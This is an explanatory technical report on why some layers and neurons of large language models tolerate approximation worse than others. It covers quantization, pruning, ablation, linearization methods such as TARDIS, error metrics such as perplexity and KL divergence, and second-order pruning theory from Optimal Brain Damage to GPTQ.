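# Why some layers and neurons of large language models matter more than others, and how approximation error measures it

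## What does it mean to approximate part of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Approximating part of the model means simplifying that part by rounding its numbers, replacing a curve with a straight line, or removing the part entirely. The rest of the model stays the same, so any change in the predictions comes from the lost detail.

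Simplifying some parts of a model does far more damage than simplifying others. Some models can lose a good share of their layers with little effect on question-answering tests, but removing a handful of neurons, or even a single weight, can wreck the output. The size of the error inside a part predicts the damage poorly unless one also knows how strongly errors there affect the rest of the model.

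Engineers want to rank a model's parts so that they can make the model smaller and faster. A model has to load all its parameters from memory for each token it generates (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*), so a smaller model is also faster. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that layers differ in how well they tolerate cuts, which the simple method of cutting every layer by the same amount ignores. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model computes its answers, want the same ranking to find the parts a model cannot do without. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) treats measuring a component's importance as a step towards finding which components carry out a given task, and eventually towards monitoring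 models and predicting their failures.

### One token through one layer

Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, on prompts like "Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives the apple to", where the right next token is "John". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued for calling this running sum the residual stream.

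A layer (also called a transformer block) consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each takes the current stream as its input and adds its result back:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. It is the only route by which the "John" early in the prompt can affect the vector that belongs to the final "to". The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. (Most models also rescale the vector before each part, a step that these formulas leave out.)

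Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write f for everything that one layer adds, which gives the residual update

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

and, for the whole stack,

final vector = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Although the model can be written as a sum of dozens of terms, dropping one can matter more than its share of the sum suggests. Each layer's input contains everything that earlier layers added, so a change in one term alters all the later ones.

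The feed-forward part has a formula of its own. In its basic form, without the constant terms,

FFN(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

where W₁ is a matrix with d rows and h columns, W₂ has h rows and d columns, and σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that acts on each of the h intermediate numbers separately. Typically h is four times d. A neuron is one of those h hidden units. Its input weights are one column of W₁ and its output weights are the matching row of W₂. With kᵢ for the column and vᵢ for the row, the same formula becomes a sum over neurons, the form that appears in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025):

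FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The letters stand for "key" and "value", after the lookup-table analogy in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The key determines which inputs switch the neuron on, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the stream.

Suppose d = 2, and a neuron has input weights k = (1, −1) and output weights (0.5, 2). Let σ be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the input x = (3, 1), the product x · k is 2, so the neuron adds 2 × (0.5, 2) = (1, 4) to the stream. For x = (1, 3), the product is −2, so the neuron adds nothing. Deleting the neuron would change only the first result, so a neuron can look useless simply because the test text never activated it.

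### From rounding to removal

Researchers use many approximations as probes. Five kinds cover most of the work, here roughly from mild to crude.

- Rounding the weights, or quantization. In the simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, as Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, set it out, one takes a group of weights, divides the range from smallest to largest into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps (b is the number of bits) and moves each weight to the nearest step. With two bits, the weights 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.
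- Replacing the activation function by a straight line, az + c. The two matrices of the feed-forward part then have no curve between them and merge into a single d-by-d matrix. If h = 4d, that takes the part from 8d² parameters to d², a saving of 87.5%. It can also be ruinous: when Hu and colleagues did this naively to a model called Falcon-7B, its accuracy on the word-prediction test Lambada fell from 75% to zero.
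- Setting some weights to zero, or pruning. A widely used method, Wanda, removes the weights for which the weight's size multiplied by the typical size of its input is smallest.
- Fixing a part's output at its average over some sample of text. The part still contributes something, but the same thing whatever the prompt.
- Skipping a whole layer. The next layer then receives the input that the missing layer would have received.

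The order reflects how much of the part's original form survives, not how much harm the approximation does. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that rounding all weights to two bits changed the model's top choice of next token at 94 to 100% of positions. Skipping one layer usually does far less harm, even though it removes the layer entirely.

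The last two items on the list are forms of ablation, which means deleting a part's contribution. Ablation requires a value to replace the part's output, and the choice of value matters a good deal. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and there is no reason to suppose it is neutral. Because all parts share one residual stream, zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task can still give later parts an input unlike any in training. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zeroing as the more aggressive choice and the average as the safer one. A third option, resample ablation, inserts the part's output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

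Li and Janson separate two effects that all these methods mix. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while "spoofing" gives later layers false information, for instance because the replacement value resembles the value for a different prompt. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage, to keep spoofing to a minimum. For the median part of GPT-2-small on the Mary-and-John prompts, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as using the average. Most of the importance measured by zeroing that part therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement. This is one small model on one narrow task, and the exact percentages probably do not carry over, but it seems safe to conclude that a part's importance depends on what replaces it.

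Computing averages, fitted lines and Wanda's scores requires some sample text, called a calibration set. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe it as a small collection of unlabelled examples that one runs through the model to obtain its internal values. Felicio used 128 windows of 512 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all. Williams and Aletras found that compressed models' performance on later tasks varied substantially with the choice of calibration text.

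### Perplexity, KL divergence and rank correlation

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an approximation lowers the first probability to 1/4, perplexity rises to about 5.

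Suppose instead that the approximation changes the three probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Perplexity is still exactly 4, although two of the three predictions have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a similar effect in real quantized models, whose log-probabilities looked like the original model's plus symmetric noise. The noise averages out when perplexity is computed, but the generated text gets worse. The paper therefore recommends that developers also report the KL divergence between the original and the altered model.

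KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the next token. With p for the original model and q for the altered one,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If there were only two tokens, and the original gave them 0.9 and 0.1 where the altered model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the direction has to be stated. Felicio puts the original model first because the question is how far its own decisions are disturbed. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative, so a shift at one position cannot cancel a shift at another when one averages over a text.

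Rank correlation measures how closely two measures agree on the order of things. Spearman's version, the usual one, is +1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. If four layers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by error and 2, 1, 3, 4 by damage, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

Users care about how well a model performs tasks, which none of these numbers measures directly. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL divergence with scores on coding, mathematics and other tests. Versions with higher divergence tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.72 across 28 quantized versions of one model and −0.86 across 41 versions of another. Among the versions that stayed close to the original, the correlation weakened to 0.00 and −0.24,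 and perplexity did no better. Part of that weakening comes from how Nikolić and colleagues defined the "close" group, since they set its boundary at a point where the correlation was no longer significant. Still, it is plausible that KL divergence and perplexity are useful for telling broken models from healthy ones but much less useful for choosing between two healthy ones.

### Local error and output damage

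We can measure an approximation's error in two places. Local error is the difference at the part itself. We can compute it from the weights. In the rounding example above, the squared changes add up to 0.02 and the squares of the original weights add up to 1.10, so the squared relative error is 0.02 / 1.10, or about 0.018. We can also compute local error from the part's outputs, by giving the original and the simplified part the same inputs and comparing the results. Jing and colleagues divide that difference by the size of the original output, because the vectors in the residual stream grow with depth and late layers would otherwise seem to have larger errors just because they handle larger numbers.

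Output damage is the change in the model's final output, measured by a rise in perplexity, a drop in accuracy, or a KL divergence above zero between the original and approximated outputs. It includes the effect of later layers, which can amplify or shrink the error.

Malinovskii and colleagues derived an approximate rule for small errors, in which each layer raises perplexity by its squared relative weight error times a constant specific to that layer, here called the layer's sensitivity coefficient. An invented model with two layers and an original perplexity of 10 shows why a layer's weight error alone doesn't determine its effect on perplexity.

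| | Squared relative error | Sensitivity coefficient | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Layer B | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |

Layer A has four times the local error of layer B but does only a fifth of the damage, so someone who ranked the two by local error would protect the wrong one. This could happen if layer A mostly writes to directions of the residual stream that have little effect on the final scores, while layer B writes to directions that affect which of the leading candidates for the next token scores highest. The rule behind the table is also less reliable when rounding is very coarse, because the errors are no longer small. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that single-layer error may then rank methods in the opposite order to the full model's perplexity.

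Real models show the same separation. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) pruned models and then readjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original outputs, either one matrix or one whole layer at a time. Both procedures left similar errors at the individual matrices, but the matrix-by-matrix models almost always had worse perplexity, though the gap became negligible at 72 billion parameters. The choice of local error also matters. Across nine compressed configurations in *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026), the error in the layers' outputs had a rank correlation of +0.97 with perplexity, while the error in the weights had one of −0.43. Nine related configurations are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that "the error of a layer" is ambiguous unless one specifies how it is measured.

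The literature uses the word "importance" for both output damage and local error. In the rest of this report, the importance of a part means the output damage that a stated approximation of it causes on stated data. Hu and colleagues instead compute their "importance scores" from how badly a straight line fits each neuron's activation function, which is a local error.

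## How unevenly does approximation error fall across layers and neurons?

The TARDIS system speeds up language models by replacing activation functions with straight lines. To build it, Hu and colleagues measured how well a line fits individual neurons. The errors differed about tenfold between the first two layers of Falcon-7B, and nearly a thousandfold between neurons in the same layer. Modest differences in how much of the activation curve each neuron uses can produce a gap that large, so the gap doesn't by itself show that some neurons are doing something very special.

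### How TARDIS folds two matrices into one

If the line az + c replaces the activation function σ, a neuron with input weights k and output weights v adds a(x · k)v + cv to the residual stream instead of σ(x · k)v. Nothing in this expression except x changes from one input to the next, so one can multiply out the rest in advance. Write kv for the d-by-d matrix that holds every product of an entry of k with an entry of v. Summing over all neurons gives

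FFN(x) ≈ xC + B, with C = Σₙ aₙkₙvₙ and B = Σₙ cₙvₙ

Each neuron can have its own line, because the sum is still a single matrix. Compilers do something similar in constant folding, which computes the fixed parts of a program before it runs. *Layer Folding* (2021) had already merged adjacent layers of neural networks this way, but unlike TARDIS, it needed retraining to bring the activation functions closer to straight lines.

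Fitting a single line to all of a neuron's inputs ruined Falcon-7B in the naive version, so TARDIS fits each neuron's line only over the range where most of its inputs fall. It runs a calibration set of eight 2,048-token samples through the model and starts the range where the neuron's inputs are densest. It then extends the range step by step to the left or right, whichever adds less error, until the range covers a required share of the inputs, such as 85%. Finally, it computes a and c by least squares. Several lines per neuron would fit better, but every combination of ranges would need its own matrix C. With r ranges for each of h neurons, that would take rʰ matrices, and h is often above 10,000.

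The error of neuron n on input x is the distance between what it should add to the stream and what it adds after the replacement:

errₙ(x) = ‖σ(z)vₙ − φₙ(z)vₙ‖ = |σ(z) − φₙ(z)| · ‖vₙ‖, where z = x · kₙ

Here φₙ is the line inside the range and the original σ outside it. The error of the whole feed-forward part is the sum of its neurons' errors. This sum is an upper limit on the error in the output, since errors that point in opposite directions cancel.

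When the model runs, TARDIS first computes xC + B as if every neuron's input were in range. A predictor, a copy of W₁ rounded to two bits, then estimates which neurons have inputs out of range. For each of those neurons, TARDIS subtracts the linear approximation's contribution and adds the exact one.

The neuron from the earlier example has k = (1, −1) and v = (0.5, 2). If its activation function is GELU, and the line 0.5z + 0.12 replaces GELU for z from −1 to 1, the neuron contributes the rows (0.25, 1) and (−0.25, −1) to C and (0.06, 0.24) to B. For x = (3, 1), the folded version gives (0.56, 2.24). But z is 2, outside the range, so TARDIS subtracts (0.56, 2.24) and adds GELU(2) × v, or about (0.98, 3.91).

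Any neuron may need this correction on some input, so the original weights have to stay available. The saving comes from loading only a few of them for each token.

### The measurements on Falcon-7B

Hu and colleagues ran 20,000 random tokens from each of three text collections through four models. In Falcon-7B, about 65% of a neuron's inputs fell within a fifth of the range between its smallest and largest inputs. In the other three models, a similar share fell within 18% to 20% of the range. One of these was LLaMA2-7B, which uses SiLU, an activation function with a curve much like GELU's.

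The paper calls this distribution "power law-like", which seems too strong. If 20,000 values are drawn from a normal distribution, 65% of them fall within about 23% of the range, which is close to the measured figure. The concentration still helps the method, because a line has to fit only a short stretch of the curve to cover most tokens.

The comparison of layers used lines that covered 65% to 95% of the inputs. At 85% coverage, the mean squared error was around 10⁻⁷ in the first layer and 10⁻⁸ in the second. Errors also varied within a single layer, from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ across a random 1% of its neurons. These neurons come from the first layer according to the text but from the tenth according to the plot's caption, so it is unclear which layer varies this much.

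These are also absolute errors, which tend to be larger in layers that handle larger numbers.

### A thousandfold gap from a sixfold difference

GELU multiplies its input by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. We can split it into a straight line and a remainder:

GELU(z) = zΦ(z) = z/2 + z(Φ(z) − ½)

The remainder has the same value at z and at −z. Suppose a neuron's inputs are spread evenly from −r to r. The best slope is then exactly one half, because tilting the line away from that slope would improve the fit on one side and worsen it by more on the other. The best constant is the remainder's average, and the mean squared error is the remainder's variance.

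Close to zero, Φ(z) − ½ is about z/√(2π), which makes the remainder about z²/√(2π). The variance of z² over the range is r⁴/5 − r⁴/9 = 4r⁴/45. Therefore

mean squared error ≈ (1/2π) × 4r⁴/45 = 2r⁴/(45π) ≈ 0.014r⁴

The approximation is good for small r and somewhat too high for larger ones. At r = 1 the exact value is about 0.011.

The error grows roughly with the fourth power of the inputs' spread, so doubling the spread multiplies the error by about 16. A 5.6-fold difference in spread is enough to produce a thousandfold difference in error, since 5.6⁴ is about 1,000. For example, half-widths of 0.009 and 0.052 give errors of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷.

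The error also depends on where on the curve the neuron operates. For a narrow range centred on a point c, the same calculation gives an error of f″(c)²r⁴/45, where f″, the second derivative of the activation function, measures how sharply it bends. GELU bends about 26 times less at −3 than at 0, so moving the range from 0 to −3 without changing its width makes the error about 660 times smaller. Real inputs aren't spread evenly, so these calculations don't reproduce the Falcon-7B numbers, but they show that errors can differ by three orders of magnitude between neurons that differ in fairly ordinary ways.

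TARDIS's error thus measures how curved the activation function is over the neuron's range of inputs, weighted by the size of its output weights. It doesn't account for what later layers do with the neuron's output, so a neuron with a high error may have little effect on the model's behaviour. If a neuron's inputs always lie between 5 and 6, where GELU(z) is almost exactly z, a line fits it nearly perfectly and its error is close to zero. Yet the neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream for every token, and deleting it might do great harm. A low error therefore means that a line can safely replace the activation function on the calibration text, but not that the neuron can safely be removed.

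### Thresholds and compression results

Hu and colleagues nevertheless use these errors as importance scores, to decide how much of each neuron's input range a line should cover. The user sets a target t for average coverage. TARDIS first divides it among the L layers:

minimize Σᵢ Eᵢtᵢ, subject to Σᵢ tᵢ = tL

where Eᵢ is the measured error of layer i and tᵢ its coverage. It then divides each layer's coverage among the layer's h neurons:

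minimize Σₙ Eᵢₙtᵢₙ, subject to Σₙ tᵢₙ = tᵢh

Suppose two layers have errors of 10 and 1, and the target is an average coverage of 85%. Equal coverage gives 0.85 × 10 + 0.85 × 1 = 9.35. Covering 70% of the inputs in the first layer and 100% in the second gives 7 + 1 = 8, with the same average coverage. If the errors were fixed, the best solution would always give as much coverage as possible to the layers that are easiest to fit. In TARDIS the errors depend on the coverage, which should weaken this effect.

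The paper doesn't compare these adaptive thresholds with a uniform one. Its results measure TARDIS as a whole, including the exact corrections, so they don't show how much the adaptive thresholds contribute.

The comparison methods were Wanda and RIA, which both prune based on weights and inputs. All three methods compressed only the feed-forward parts. At 80% compression, their perplexities on the WikiText-2 test were as follows.

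| Model | Original | Wanda | RIA | TARDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 6.6 | 1,489 | 7,796 | 13.4 |
| Falcon2-11B | 5.2 | 1,715 | 1,427 | 11.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 14.1 | 467 | 481 | 387 |
| GPT2-XL | 17.4 | 110,000 | 17,000 | 313 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.9 | 8,429 | 20,000 | 11.1 |

At this level, Wanda and RIA break every model and TARDIS breaks two, so the size of TARDIS's lead mostly reflects how badly the other methods fail. The comparison is fairer at 70% compression, where Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 7.3 with TARDIS, 23.2 with RIA and 65.0 with Wanda. At 50%, the three methods were close, at 6.9, 7.3 and 8.4.

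OPT-6.7B is a special case because its activation function is ReLU and about 95% of the inputs are negative, so ReLU turns them into zero. A single line fits almost all of them, and TARDIS produced the same model at every compression level.

TARDIS fell behind its rivals most clearly on Lambada, a word-prediction test. At 50% compression, Falcon-7B scored 73.0% with TARDIS and 78.4% with Wanda, compared with 74.5% uncompressed. BLOOMZ-7B1 scored lower with TARDIS than with either rival at all three compression levels. The same was true of GPT2-XL at 50% and 70%, and at 50% its perplexity was also worse on two of the three text collections. Hu and colleagues suggest that small models like GPT2-XL magnify the approximation error. Size may explain the GPT2-XL results, but it wouldn't explain the losses on BLOOMZ-7B1, which is about as large as Falcon-7B.

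In practice, 80% compression made Falcon-7B generate text 1.6 times as fast in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

### Why gated feed-forward parts defeat the folding

None of the models in the table has a gated feed-forward part, which Hu and colleagues found in about 53% of the most popular text-generation models. The usual kind is SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users, gives the formula

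FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate))W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, u and g, and adds (x · u) × SiLU(x · g) × v to the stream. If the line az + c replaces SiLU, the neuron adds

a(x · u)(x · g)v + c(x · u)v

The second term folds as before, but the first multiplies the input by itself. For example, with u = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), it contains the product x₁x₂, which no matrix applied to x can produce. Belrose and Rigg (2025) also note in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* that a gated part is still quadratic when its activation function is just z.

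Folding the quadratic version would require storing a weight for each combination of a pair of input entries and an output entry, or about d³/2 numbers. LLaMA-2-7B has d = 4,096 and h = 11,008, so each of its feed-forward parts has 3dh weights, or about 135 million. The folded version would need about 34 billion, 254 times as many, which matches the figure Hu and colleagues report.

Another option is to hold the gate fixed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes SiLU(xW_gate) for one input and treats the result as a constant, which makes the gated part exactly linear in x. The resulting matrix is correct only for that input, so the method can help analyse a single prediction but doesn't make the model smaller.

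### Fitting a line to the whole feed-forward part

We can avoid the algebra by approximating the whole feed-forward part at once instead of each neuron separately. We record its inputs x and its outputs on some text, then find the matrix W and constant b that make xW + b as close as possible to the outputs. This works for both gated and ungated parts because the fit uses only the recorded inputs and outputs, not the formula that connects them.

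Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for every layer of three small models, each with 12 layers and d = 768. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU. The table gives the percentage of variance in each part's output that the best linear fit explains on held-out text.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 92 | 96 |
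| 2 | 95 | 45 | 47 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 66 | 59 |
| 4 | 65 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 58 | 72 | 39 |
| 6 | 40 | 74 | 37 |
| 7 | 30 | 71 | 42 |
| 8 | 25 | 78 | 44 |
| 9 | 22 | 82 | 50 |
| 10 | 27 | 84 | 50 |
| 11 | 67 | 86 | 56 |
| 12 | 71 | 99 | 90 |

The unexplained share in GPT-2 runs from 0.4% in the third layer to 78% in the ninth. The models share no common pattern across depth, and the two GELU models differ in which layers are nearly linear, so the activation function alone can't explain the unevenness. The choice of text mattered much less. When Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the profiles across layers correlated at 0.95 or more with the originals.

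The linear fit can explain a high percentage of a layer's total variance and still fit many of its output coordinates poorly. In GPT-2's third layer, it explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the variance of the median output coordinate. The total is so high because one coordinate varies far more than the others and is almost perfectly linear.

The fitting method can also inflate the measured error. Whipp trained a linear map on GPT-2's second layer by gradient descent, and after 3,000 steps it explained about 25% of the variance, which would suggest that the layer is strongly nonlinear. The exact solution for the linear map explains 95%.

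Whipp then inserted the fitted lines into the models. In llama-160m's first layer, where the line explains 96% of the variance, it raised perplexity by 76 from a base of about 41. In two layers of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, lines that explained only 4 to 7% of the variance raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 from a base of 19.8. The two models differ in many ways, but the results show that a line can fit a layer well and still raise perplexity substantially.

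Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured directly how much the same kind of replacement damages the output of larger models without gates. Replacing a single feed-forward part of GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the feed-forward part of the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. Balogh suspects the results differ because Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them in sequence. The models also differ in other ways, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of running the parts in parallel.

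The damage was also uneven across tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, using a linear approximation in one middle layer raised the loss by a median of 0.003 per token, but by at least 0.45 for the worst 5%. Token identity did not help predict which tokens would be most affected. The benefit of the nonlinear computation for a token in one text was almost uncorrelated with its benefit for the same token in another text (correlations of 0.04 and −0.06). This makes it hard to list in advance the words for which the linear approximation is safe.

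### Replacing whole layers

A linear map can also replace entire layers, including attention. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) looks for a run of layers that barely changes the direction of the residual stream, and removes it. It then fits a matrix T, applied to the output of the feed-forward part just before the gap, to bring the stream there as close as possible to what it would have been after the removed layers. The last step of a feed-forward part, even a gated one, is multiplication by W_down, so T can be merged into that matrix without adding parameters.

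Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average score on ten tests after a quarter of the model was removed, without retraining. Gromov and colleagues' approach of simply cutting layers and then retraining kept 90.3%. The losses varied widely between tests, however. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (46.8% to 46.4%), while the score on a test of Chinese idioms fell from 41.6% to 25.2%.

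*SHIFT-LLM* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each missing layer its own correction. The model adds xA + b instead of the layer's update fₗ(x). The method fits A and b to the missing updates by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. The corrections for consecutive missing layers merge exactly into one.

How much the correction helped depended on which layers were removed. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 71.0% accuracy on seven tests. With a quarter of its layers cut from the end, it averaged 43.3%, and the correction raised this to 59.1%. When the layers cut were instead those whose removal least affected perplexity, accuracy was 61.2% before the correction, which added only a point.

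On Vicuna-7B, with layers chosen by the perplexity rule, the correction lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell even though the correction can't have increased any skipped layer's local squared error on the calibration inputs that Bahri and colleagues used to fit it. Setting A and b to zero is the same as skipping the layer, so the best fit on those inputs is at least as accurate as skipping.

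## How does an error inside one layer reach the model's output?

A correction can lower the local error and still reduce accuracy, as on Vicuna-7B. One reason is that an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Two errors of the same size can increase the loss by very different amounts if the loss rises steeply in one direction and hardly at all in the other.

The standard explanation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the trained weights by a polynomial. This explains why the loss should rise with the square of a small error, and it gives a rate of increase for each weight or layer. We can see where these rates come from by following the error from layer to layer.

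### Why damage grows with the square of the error

Write w for the list of all the model's weights and δ for the changes that an approximation makes to them. Then

loss(w + δ) − loss(w) = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

The slope gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as weight i increases, and hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j increases. The numbers hᵢⱼ form a square table called the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves as a single weight changes, and the other entries measure how pairs of weights interact. The higher-order terms multiply three or more δs together, so they are tiny when the δs are small.

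Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. At a minimum no such direction remains, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. The damage then comes from the second sum, and halving every δ cuts that sum to a quarter.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, with h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = h₂₁ = 0.9. Lowering both weights by 1 increases the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9. Lowering one by 1 and raising the other by 1 increases the loss by only ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The two errors are the same size, but the first increases the loss 19 times as much. Weights interact like this when they multiply inputs that tend to rise and fall together, so opposite changes to the weights mostly cancel.

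Real language models are only roughly at a minimum, because developers stop training before the loss stops falling and the calibration text differs from the training text. The first sum may therefore not be exactly zero. As Malinovskii and colleagues point out, it still averages to zero if the rounding errors do, whatever the slopes are. It is also zero if we measure damage by the KL divergence from the original model, which is at its minimum at the original weights by definition, even if training stopped early.

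### Optimal Brain Damage and its descendants

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used the expansion to decide which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. The network had 2,578 free parameters, so even its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. To make the problem manageable, they took the slopes to be zero, dropped the higher-order terms and ignored all interactions between weights. Deleting a weight of value uᵢ means δᵢ = −uᵢ, which leaves

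saliencyᵢ = ½hᵢᵢuᵢ²

Saliency predicts a weight's importance, and a smaller weight can have a higher saliency than a larger one. A weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with curvature 4 has a saliency of 0.5, so deleting the smaller weight would do more harm. Computing the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the slopes.

The predicted loss matched the measured loss until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. Beyond that, the network did worse than predicted. They attribute this to interactions between weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. The two-weight example shows the effect of interactions, since each weight has a saliency of 0.5 but deleting both raises the loss by 1.9. Still, deleting weights in order of saliency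 raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance.

Le Cun and colleagues also used saliencies to look for removable parts in an older network with 10,000 parameters. Removing its second-to-last layer halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on new ones. The network still misclassified fewer of the new digits, so even a perfect prediction of the loss would have been a poor guide to accuracy in this case.

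Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that ignoring interactions often leads to removing the wrong weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian H and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted one. When it deletes weight q, it changes the weights by

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (row q of H⁻¹)

In the two-weight example, this deletes the first weight and raises the second from 1 to 1.9. The loss rises by 0.095 instead of 0.5.

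The full Hessian of a language model with billions of weights is far too large to store or invert. *First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) traces how later methods avoided this problem. Optimal Brain Compression replaced the model's loss with the squared error in the output of a single weight matrix. Each row of the matrix then has the Hessian 2XXᵀ, where X holds the calibration inputs to that matrix. The method also extended the formula from pruning to quantization by replacing the deleted weight w_q with the rounding error. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, made this fast enough for language models. It rounds a matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each one. The order of the columns turned out to matter little, so GPTQ doesn't search for the best one.

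These methods kept the mathematics of the expansion but applied it to a different quantity. Le Cun and colleagues predicted the change in the network's loss, whereas GPTQ minimizes the error in the output of one weight matrix. The matrix 2XXᵀ is computed only from the inputs to that weight matrix, so it doesn't account for what later layers do with the output. GPTQ can therefore find a good way to round a given matrix, but its error figures don't show which matrices most need extra precision.

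Zheng and colleagues also question the assumption that the slopes are zero. They argue that GPTQ's adjustments push the remaining weights away from the minimum, so slopes build up as the method runs. Their method, FOEM, corrects for this by treating the slope as proportional to how far the weights have moved. Llama3-70B rounded to three bits scored 74.9% on the MMLU knowledge test with FOEM and 51.7% with GPTQ, compared with 78.6% for the original model. The gain was much smaller on Llama2-7B, where perplexity fell from 6.38 to 6.33 at three bits and stayed at 5.61 at four.

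The explanation for FOEM seems weaker than its results. In the two-weight example, the slope for the second weight after the adjustment is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 × 0.9 = 0, because the adjustment minimizes the loss once the first weight is removed. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the adjustments are exact, no slopes build up in the remaining weights. Any slopes that FOEM corrects must come from approximations in the method or from higher-order terms. The correction also pulls the weights back towards their original values, which may help for a different reason.

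### The assumptions behind the linearity theorem

Malinovskii and colleagues returned to the model's own output, and applied the expansion to whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Their linearity theorem is the full form of the rule behind the sensitivity coefficients:

expected PPL(Ŵ) ≈ PPL(W) + Σₗ αₗtₗ²

tₗ² = expected ‖Ŵₗ − Wₗ‖² / ‖Wₗ‖²

Here Ŵₗ is the rounded version of matrix Wₗ, ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and αₗ is its sensitivity coefficient. The sum is over weight matrices, and each layer has several.

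The formula follows from the second-order term in a few steps. An error with relative size t in a matrix W has length t‖W‖. If it points in the direction u, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, the second-order term is

½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ = t² × ½‖W‖² Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

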